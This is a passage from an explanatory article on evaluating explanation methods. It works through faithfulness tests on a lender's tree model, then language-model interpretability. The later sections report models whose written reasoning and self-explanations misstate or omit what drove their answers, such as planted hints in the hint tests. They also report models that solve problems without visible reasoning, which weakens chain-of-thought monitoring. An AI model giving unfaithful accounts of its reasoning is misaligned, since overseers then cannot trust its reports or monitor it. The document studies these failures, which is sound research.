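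A global surrogate imitates the opaque model across all cases. The lender could have the model score all its past applicants and then train a small decision tree to predict those scores. Because the tree is trained on scores rather than on whether people repaid, it describes the model's behavior. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a trade-off between how simple a surrogate is, how many cases it covers and how accurately it describes them. They compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers use successfully because they know where it stops being accurate. A surrogate can easily mislead a lay reader who doesn't know its limits.

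If the lender only wants to know about one feature, it can draw a partial dependence curve. As Sankaran explains, this needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The analyst sets every past applicant's debts to 6,000, averages the model's scores, and repeats this for other amounts. The curve shows how the average score varies with debt, but averaging can hide that debt matters more for people with missed payments.

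### Which method to use

The recipient's question narrows the choice, but whichever method the lender picks, it still has to check the results against the model.

| Method | Question | Access needed | What it leaves open | Skill needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which readable features move the output near this case? | Inputs and outputs, plus data to set the ranges | The exact size of each contribution, and behaviour further away | Regression and sampling, subject knowledge for the ranges |
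| Shapley values (SHAP) | How does the gap between this case and a reference divide among the features? | Inputs and outputs for Kernel SHAP, the trees themselves for TreeSHAP, reference cases for most versions | What would happen if one feature changed | Knowing the versions and defending a reference |
| Counterfactual search | What different input would have changed the result? | Inputs and outputs, or gradients for a faster search | How much each feature contributed, and whether the change is possible in life | Optimisation, subject knowledge for scales and limits |
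| Saliency map | Which pixels or other inputs is the output most sensitive to? | Gradients, so usually the network's internals | What the model recognised there | Experience with neural networks, a reference for integrated gradients |
| Similar cases | Which past cases does the model treat like this one? | Training records and usually the model's internals | Which features made them similar | Choosing a similarity measure, protecting personal data |
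| Global surrogate | What rough rules does the model follow overall? | Inputs and outputs for many cases | Whether the rules hold for a particular person | Basic modelling, measuring where the surrogate fails |

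## Checking an explanation against the model

The lender's Shapley calculation gives the refused applicant +5 points for income, −15 for debts and −20 for missed payments. The data scientists should check whether these numbers describe the trees correctly before a loan officer or the applicant reads them. Neither reader can check this, because the officer sees only a score and a chart, and the applicant sees only a letter.

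These checks are model-centred, so they need no human participants. They also matter legally in the United States, where the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons in a refusal notice to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as requiring faithfulness.

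### Faithful or only plausible

A faithful explanation describes what the model actually does, and a plausible one convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse the two, and gives the example of a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to produce a reason for each of a model's outputs. Trained on loan officers' old letters, such a program would imitate the officers and give plausible reasons, such as debts or missed payments, regardless of what the loan model's trees had used.

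An explanation can also look wrong but describe the model correctly. In a well-known example from the developers of LIME, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and the explanation highlighted the snow. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that this explanation would score badly when compared with an outline of the animal, although it correctly showed how a bad classifier worked. Anyone who rejected it for looking odd would have discarded evidence that the classifier was flawed.

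A strange explanation can come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method. The lender can't tell which from the explanation alone, so it has a reason to test faithfulness first. If the attribution passes, an implausible result probably means the model is at fault. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, likewise interpret a faithful but implausible explanation as a sign that the model may have learned noise.

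### Twelve properties, and which a computer can check

A good explanation needs more than faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 and sorted the qualities researchers look for into twelve properties, in three groups.

| Group | Property | In the loan case | Can a computer check it without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The trees really did use the stated reasons | Yes |
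| Content | Completeness | The reasons account for the whole refusal | Yes for the output, rarely for the model's inner workings |
| Content | Consistency | The same applicant gets the same explanation every time | Yes |
| Content | Continuity | Nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations | Yes |
| Content | Contrastivity | The explanation of a refusal differs from that of an approval | Yes |
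| Content | Covariate complexity | The features mean something to people | Partly, if someone has labelled the concepts |
| Presentation | Compactness | The letter gives three reasons and not thirty | Yes, by counting |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and order make the reasons clear | Hardly, beyond the fluency of a text or the realism of an image |
| Presentation | Confidence | The explanation includes accurate information on its own certainty or the model's | Yes, if it gives any |
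| User | Context | The explanation suits the applicant's needs | Only through stand-ins, such as an assumed cost for each change |
| User | Coherence | The reasons fit what people already know | Only against answers that people prepared earlier |
| User | Controllability | The applicant can question or correct the explanation | No, the known measures need people's feedback |

Correctness in this list corresponds to faithfulness, and coherence to plausibility. Nauta and colleagues found at least one computed measure for each of the twelve properties, but the measures for properties in the user group still depend indirectly on people.

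Developers often report how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's and call this "fidelity", a measure that is easy to misuse. Nauta and colleagues count it as completeness, because matching outputs don't show that the surrogate and the model reach them the same way. A small surrogate tree might also score the applicant 30, but using income alone.

### Removing features

The most common test of correctness is to remove features and record how the output changes. The trees need a number in every field, so instead of deleting a feature, the tester resets it to the reference applicant's value. If the attribution is right, resetting the features with the largest contributions first should move the score towards approval fastest.

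| Order of resetting | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debts, income | 30 | 54 | 66 | 60 |
| Income, debts, missed payments | 30 | 26 | 44 | 60 |

Both rows end at 60, because by then the reference applicant has replaced the real one. In the first row, which follows the attribution, the first reset raises the score above 52. In the second row, which reverses the order, the score stays below 52 until the last reset. Resetting income lowers the score in both rows, as it should, because income had a positive contribution.

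The test rules out income as the main reason for the refusal, but it is much less informative about the other two features. If the tester resets debts first and missed payments second, the score goes 30, 50, 66, 60, almost the same as in the first row.

It also checks only the order. Suppose a faulty program had returned −28 for missed payments, −3 for debts and +1 for income. These numbers add up to −30 too, and they put the features in the same order, so they would pass with an identical result. Shanklin and colleagues describe a stricter measure called explanation infidelity, which compares the changes an attribution predicts with those that occur:

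infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

In a simple version for the loan, the tester resets every possible group of features. The real attribution predicts that resetting missed payments will add 20 points, and it adds 24. It predicts that resetting debts will add 15, and it adds 20. The average squared error over all seven groups is 12 for the real attribution and 76 for the faulty one. Even a correctly calculated attribution has some error here, because no three fixed numbers can exactly reproduce the trees' joint penalty for debts and missed payments.

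### What to put in a removed feature's place

Halfway through the second row, the model scores someone who earns 36,000, owes 6,000 and has missed three payments. Such people exist but may be rare. With more features, the test soon produces applicants who can't exist, such as one with no open loans and 18,000 of loan debt. The trees' training data included no one like this, so their score is more or less arbitrary. A large jump may then reflect how unusual the input is rather than how important the feature is.

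Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the removed features. But that tests a different model from the one that refused the applicant, as Nauta and colleagues note.

The replacement value can also determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, replacing the most important pixels with black, average colours, noise and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed with the substitute. The paper proves that this happens even for linear models, where one group of methods is optimal when the replacement is zero and another is optimal when random noise is added.

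The additive scorecard shows why. One applicant owes 18,000 and has missed one payment. Resetting debts to the reference moves the score by 12 points, and resetting the missed payment moves it by 6, so debts matter more. If the tester instead changes each figure by one unit, a missed payment moves the score by 6 points and a thousand of debt moves it by 1, so the missed payment matters more. Both results are correct, because the first test measures the effect of the applicant's difference from the reference and the second measures the effect of a one-unit change.

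Picard and colleagues found that no existing substitute both removed the information in an image and kept the image realistic. A related test, insertion, starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels back. Its rankings were steadier, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything the network had seen in training. The test is easier for a lender with a dozen meaningful columns, who can run it with two or three sensible reference applicants to see whether the ranking stays the same.

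### Randomising the model

A saliency map for a photo of a bird usually shows the bird's outline, which people tend to take as proof that the network used the bird to make its prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of a trained network with random numbers. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They started at the output and went layer by layer, redrawing the map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should degrade as the weights are replaced.

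Maps from plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible, so someone looking only at the pictures would have missed the change, but the signed rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

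A second test used networks that had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels on their training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

These results changed how researchers test saliency maps, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct because, as Nauta and colleagues explain, a map can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

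Tree ensembles have no layers of weights to randomize, but the lender can run the second test by shuffling which past loans ended in default, retraining the trees and explaining the same applicants again. If missed payments still rank first by the same margin, the explanation doesn't reflect anything the model learned about default.

### Small changes and repeated runs

Suppose a tester raises the applicant's debts from 18,000 to 18,100. If the score is still 30, the attribution should stay almost the same. If the score drops to 25, a faithful explanation has to change too. The tester has to check the score first because decision trees split on thresholds, and even a small increase in debts can cross one.

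Stability is a prerequisite for faithfulness, as Pinto and Paquette say, but only where the model itself is stable. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a program that gave missed payments as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

Repeated runs on the same applicant and model test whether the explanation changes when only the random numbers inside the explanation method change. Exact methods such as TreeSHAP pass automatically, but LIME and Kernel SHAP may not. If seven runs out of ten put missed payments first and three put debts first, the main reason in the applicant's letter depends on chance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat this consistency as a property of the method rather than of any one explanation.

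### When methods disagree

A lender that compares two explanation methods to catch errors may find that they disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

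Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The last two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses.

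In the earlier loan example, the two largest contributions are missed payments and debts when the reference applicant owes 6,000. When the reference applicant owes 18,000, they are missed payments and income, because the contribution of debts drops to zero. Feature agreement for the top two is therefore 1/2. The stricter versions also give 1/2, because missed payments rank first with a negative sign both times. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each divides the gap to a different reference applicant.

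The experiments applied six explanation methods to eight models on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features. For news texts, most pairs had fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

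When other practitioners saw conflicting pairs of explanations, in 86% of their answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. It is better to return to the question the explanation is meant to answer. If the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, neither attribution answers that, so the lender doesn't need to choose between them.

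Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence. Two methods can make the same mistake if both fill in feature values without accounting for how the features are related. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models partly to make explanation methods agree. A lender that trains its model this way can't treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

### What no attribution can provide

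Some explanations can fail even with good settings and enough samples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to do better than guessing at how a model responds to a change in one feature.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model is just a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would get alone.

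An example with debt shows how the proof works. Suppose the reference applicant owes 6,000 and scores 60, while an otherwise identical applicant owes 18,000 and scores 50. In one possible model, the score falls steadily between those two points, so repaying 1,000 would raise the second applicant's score. In another, the score drops to 40 at 12,000 of debt and climbs back to 50 at 18,000, so repaying 1,000 would lower it. A complete method has to account for the full difference from the distant reference, so it assigns debt a contribution of −10 in both models. Someone who sees only the −10 can't tell which model produced it.

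Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, under two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the case in question, with some of the reference data lying outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend, which neural networks are and linear models aren't. Then any rule for reading attributions satisfies

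specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where each term is the rule's worst-case success rate for one of the two behaviours. A coin toss does equally well.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a lender's trees may not be that bad. It also doesn't strictly apply to trees, because their output changes in steps rather than continuously, though the two debt curves would cause the same problem if drawn in steps. The average results are less extreme but still poor. For one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. In experiments on neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method was much use on images.

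The lender can find out how repaying debt would change the score by rerunning the trees with debts of 17,000, 16,000 and so on. This takes little computation.

More recent proofs concern features that carry much the same information, such as total debt and monthly repayments. Equally accurate models may rely on either one, so the two may swap places in the importance ranking when a lender retrains its model each month. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that in this situation no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but it no longer orders the related features among themselves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups instead. Shanklin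 and colleagues describe how researchers at the bank Wells Fargo did something similar for refusal notices, combining related features into one factor, such as credit history, before computing Shapley values.

### Measures that contradict each other

The lender can't settle whether an explanation is faithful by computing a single score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another, and recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

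Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures for checking explanations in a common form and found that they conflict because each tests a different claim. Some test whether the attribution predicts changes in the score. Others test whether the model depends on the named features, or whether those features are sufficient to support the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has three missed payments or is bankrupt, and an applicant is both. "Three missed payments" passes the test of sufficiency because it is enough for a refusal. It fails the test of dependence because the applicant would still be refused for bankruptcy without the missed payments.

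They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, but whoever uses it has to specify what the explanation claims, which alternatives to compare it with, and how to combine the results. That seems right, and it makes the statement "our explanations are 94% faithful" nearly meaningless without these details. For refusal notices, they find that the law and the purpose of the notice justify some of these choices and leave others open.

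Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) have a deeper complaint. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that researchers should define a correct explanation before building methods to produce one. Their main example is a feature that helps a model without being related to the outcome. Let x₂ have nothing to do with the outcome y, and let x₁ = y − x₂. A perfect model computes

x₁ + x₂ = y.

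The model gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about y. A medical model might use age this way, to correct blood pressure for what is normal at that age. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all mark such a feature as important, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that age raises the risk of the disease.

Removal tests won't catch this, because the model does rely on the feature. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still mislead about the world. That is acceptable when a lender is explaining its own decision, since the applicant asked what the model did, but not when the lender uses the same chart to decide what makes people default. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such conclusions require knowledge of how the data arose, which no current attribution method provides.

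### Tests with a known answer

The most direct check is to run the explanation method on a model whose workings the tester already knows. The additive scorecard moves the applicant's score from 60 to 36, with +6 for income, −12 for debts and −18 for missed payments. An attribution program that returns any other values has a bug or the wrong settings.

A harder test adds the −6 for the combination of debts and missed payments, which brings the score to 30. Shapley values split this joint penalty equally between the two, giving +6, −15 and −21. The tester can check that the program does this, but treating an equal split as the right answer is a convention. *XAI-Units* (2025) collects such unit tests for attribution methods and notes that, without known answers, other measures give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

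Explanation methods have performed poorly in tests where the correct explanation is known. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and concludes that an explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports a benchmark of images containing tetrominoes, the shapes from Tetris. Popular methods did not consistently highlight the shapes, and an edge detector that ignored the model sometimes did better.

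Software that passes such a test can still explain the trees incorrectly, because they may behave in ways the test model doesn't. Counterfactuals are easier to verify. If the lender tells the applicant that a clean payment record would have been enough, running the real model once with that change gives a score of 54, which confirms the claim.

### Whether interpretable models can skip all this

Sokol and Vogt would exempt interpretable models from these checks, and they are right when the explanation is the complete model. A fully printed scorecard is the model itself, so there is no need to test its faithfulness by removing features.

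However, people rarely see the complete form, and the summary they do see can mislead them. Suppose the lender uses an additive model with the extra −6 for debts and missed payments together, and shows its officers only one curve per feature. An officer who adds up the curves for this applicant gets 36, but the model's score is 30. Each curve is accurate, but the chart leaves out the −6, and the officer has no way to notice.

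A list of "main reasons" also depends on the choice of reference applicant, even when the list comes from an exact scorecard. Haufe and colleagues add that the perfect model in their example is linear, so a reader can misunderstand its weights just as easily.

Interpretable models therefore still need a check, but a much smaller one. A tester works out the scores for a few hundred past applications using only what the officer or applicant will see, then compares them with the model's scores. If the display doesn't contain enough to work out a score, the lender should label it as a summary.

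### A minimum set of checks

For the trees, a lender could reasonably require the following checks before it sends any letters and after each retraining. Someone outside the team that built the system should run them, because a developer can deliberately make a post-hoc explanation misleading.

| Check | What the tester does | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds up the contributions and reruns every counterfactual on the model in use | A bug, an old version of the model or an explanation of the wrong output |
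| Known answer | Explains a scorecard with one planted combination | The software or its settings are wrong |
| Repeated runs | Explains the same applicants with ten random seeds | Chance decides some of the reasons, so the method needs more samples |
| Shuffled outcomes | Retrains on shuffled defaults several times and explains again | The explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Removal | Resets features in order of attribution, in reverse and at random, with at least two references | The order is wrong, or the resets create impossible applicants |
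| Small changes | Alters figures slightly and keeps the cases where the score holds | Trivial differences between applicants change their letters |
| Second method | Compares the top reasons and their signs | The methods answer different questions, or one of them is wrong |

The lender should stop the letters if any of the first four failures occurs, because each points to a fault it can find and fix. The last three need judgement. For example, if the removal test can't separate the effects of debts and missed payments, the lender can name both in the letter without ranking them.

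## Applying the layers to language models

The lender can check its trees because the parts of its system are separate. The trees produced the score of 30, TreeSHAP produced the contributions, and a person wrote the letter. Suppose the lender instead gives the whole application to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The model writes "refuse", adds a paragraph about debts and missed payments, and then answers the applicant's questions in a chat. The same network has produced the decision, the reasons and the conversation.

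This makes a wrong reason hard to trace. "Your debts were too high" may record a step that led to the refusal, or it may just be a typical sentence from refusal letters, and the lender can't tell which from the wording. The four layers no longer match separate components, but the lender can still use them to sort its evidence about the model.

| Evidence | Layer | What it requires | Who can use it |
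|---|---|---|---|
| A network built so that people can read its parts | Model | Training a special model | Its developers, and auditors if the parts have names |
| Features and circuits recovered from a trained network | Explanation method | The network's weights and internal signals | Interpretability researchers |
| Reruns with altered inputs | Explanation method | Inputs and outputs | Developers and auditors, who can pass a tested result on to applicants |
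| Reasoning written before the answer | Model and content at once | The full text | Developers looking for faults |
| An account written after the answer | Method, content and wording at once | One more question to the model | Anyone can read it, but few can check it |

### Networks built to be read

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network in which billions of numbers, called weights, set how strongly each unit affects the others. In an ordinary transformer, almost none of the weights are zero, so each unit is connected to many others. Each unit also responds to many unrelated things.

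In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most connections missing. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections makes it hard to spread a computation across hundreds of units, so the model tends to represent each concept in one place.

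The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers gave them twenty small tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the place where the text has to close.

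The explanation of another circuit passed a stricter test than looking sensible, because it correctly predicted an unexpected failure. The circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did so, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

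Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day per circuit. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one by one. Still, nobody can follow such a network from input to output the way a loan officer follows a scorecard.

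Concept-based language models have reached a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It applies the concept bottleneck, the design of the arthritis model for X-rays, to text. The developers extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. They then placed a concept layer just before the model's output, so that in outline

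score of a candidate word = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else.

The sum is exact, and a developer can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes. The sum includes "everything else" because no list of concepts is complete. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may throw away information the task needs.

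Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training. The developers' comparison of models with and without the concept layer gives a better estimate of the layer's effect. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the penalty was small and didn't grow with scale. If this holds for much larger models, the penalty for readability will be far smaller than the sparse transformers suggest.

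However, the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary, opaque transformer with eight billion parameters still determines how active each concept is. If "financial hardship" pushed the lender's model towards "refuse", an auditor could see how much the concept contributed, but would need a further attribution to find which line of the application had activated it. The leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in smaller concept models could also occur here.

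### Recovering features from a trained network

A lender is far more likely to use an ordinary language model than one designed to be interpretable. Researchers who want to know what happens inside an ordinary model have to identify its concepts after training, and examining individual units isn't enough. Under a widely held hypothesis called superposition, the network represents many more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

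A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. The researchers run large amounts of text through the model and record the activations, the numbers that its units produce at some point in the network. They then train a second, much simpler network to turn each set of activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, most of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. A common version minimises

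|a − Df|² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|,

where the columns of D are the patterns of activation that correspond to the features. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Next, someone looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. If it responds to late bills, bounced cheques and arrears, the name might be "missed payments".

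Circuit analysis then traces how features affect each other and the output. The resulting diagrams can be enormous. Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. They also discuss a method from the AI company Anthropic that draws a separate graph for each prompt. It works on commercial models but only partly explains how attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, selects which positions to draw from.

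These methods look inside the network, but their explanations are still post-hoc because a separate algorithm produces them after training. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and people name the features. Madsen and colleagues point out that a feature can help to rebuild an activation without being a unit the network computes with. To check whether the network uses the "missed payments" feature, a researcher has to suppress it and see whether the refusal becomes less likely.

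Gao and colleagues' work shows that the boundary between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations depends on how a model is used. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse transformer alongside an ordinary one and connected the two with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they altered the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A sparse transformer that is itself deployed is a more readable model, but one used to explain another model is a surrogate and needs the same checks as any other surrogate.

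Few people can do this work, because it takes access to the network's weights, which a lender that rents its model usually doesn't have, and the skill to design such interventions. A loan applicant could do nothing with a list of active features. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise consider these methods too complex for anyone without advanced expertise.

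The lender can still delete the missed payments from the file and run the model again without examining the network's internals. But the checks that worked for the trees need more care with a language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also keep its answer after the relevant words are gone, because it relies on what it learned in training. One changed answer proves little, so the lender should run both versions of the file many times.

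### Reasoning before the answer, accounts after it

Language models write two kinds of text that look like explanations. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out steps before giving its answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can affect the answer. The model writes a self-explanation when someone asks for one after it has answered, so this text can't have affected that answer. It is a post-hoc explanation produced by the model itself.

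A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the computation that produced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features did something like looking up "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", while others did addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

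Reasoning that comes before the answer may not have affected it either. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Networks often have several ways to reach the same result. A tester could change "three missed payments" to "no missed payments" in the model's reasoning and see whether it still refuses the loan. Such edits have the same weakness as the removal tests on the trees, because the altered text may be unlike anything the model would have written.

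Models' written reasoning also covers less of their work than it used to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the problems earlier models solved. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text, so they expect it to increase further.

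### Tests with a planted hint

Most of the evidence on whether written reasoning is faithful comes from one kind of experiment. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since there the hint must have had an effect, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The result is

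disclosure rate = switches where the text mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

A lender could try this by adding the note "The branch manager would refuse this one" to the file. If the note turns approvals into refusals but the model's reasoning mentions only debts, the reasoning omits a factor that decided the case.

Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In another study they cite, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning, did so only 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the comparison of reasoning models that included R1 used only hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people. The rate evidently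 depends heavily on the hint, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general.

Results also depend on which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of open-weight models with the answers that users see. By a keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. The count can't show that a model treated the hint as a reason, since the model may have mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. Still, a lender that stores the reasoning but shows its officers only the final answer may be showing them the text that reveals less about what influenced the model.

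Zaman and Srivastava think that these tests measure the wrong thing. A short text can't list everything that influenced a network, so a missing hint may mean that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. They first reproduced the earlier result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention the hint. They then replaced each text that omitted the hint with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

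They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the file's formatting or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. This supports their explanation for the professor's hint but counts against it for the others. Even where repeated sampling works, it is of little use to a rejected applicant, who gets only one letter.

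### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

Hint tests are designed to find failures, whereas Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked how much useful information self-explanations contain. If a model relied on a patient's age for a diagnosis and its explanation mentions age, someone who reads the explanation should be better at predicting the model's diagnosis for an older patient.

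They turned records from well-known datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, into short descriptions, and had 18 models answer a yes-or-no question about each and explain the answer. Another language model then saw a second real record that differed in at most two features and predicted what the first model would answer, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

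gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, including stronger ones. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

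The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that a loan officer would get the same benefit. An explanation can also help someone predict a model's answers without accurately describing how the model computes them. Someone who believed Claude's inaccurate account of adding by carrying the one would still correctly predict its answers to other sums. For a lender, though, knowing how the model would treat a slightly different applicant is often more useful than knowing which internal features produced the result.

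### Whether such text counts as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought alone doesn't explain a model's output. They require four things of a faithful account: each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the reasoning, the text has to include every critical cause, and the steps have to be sound. They doubt that transformers can reliably meet these conditions, because a transformer does many computations in parallel and a text can describe only one line of thought at a time. They also worry that people already rely too much on chain-of-thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and 21.7% had a method or a safety argument that depended on the reasoning being faithful. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did.

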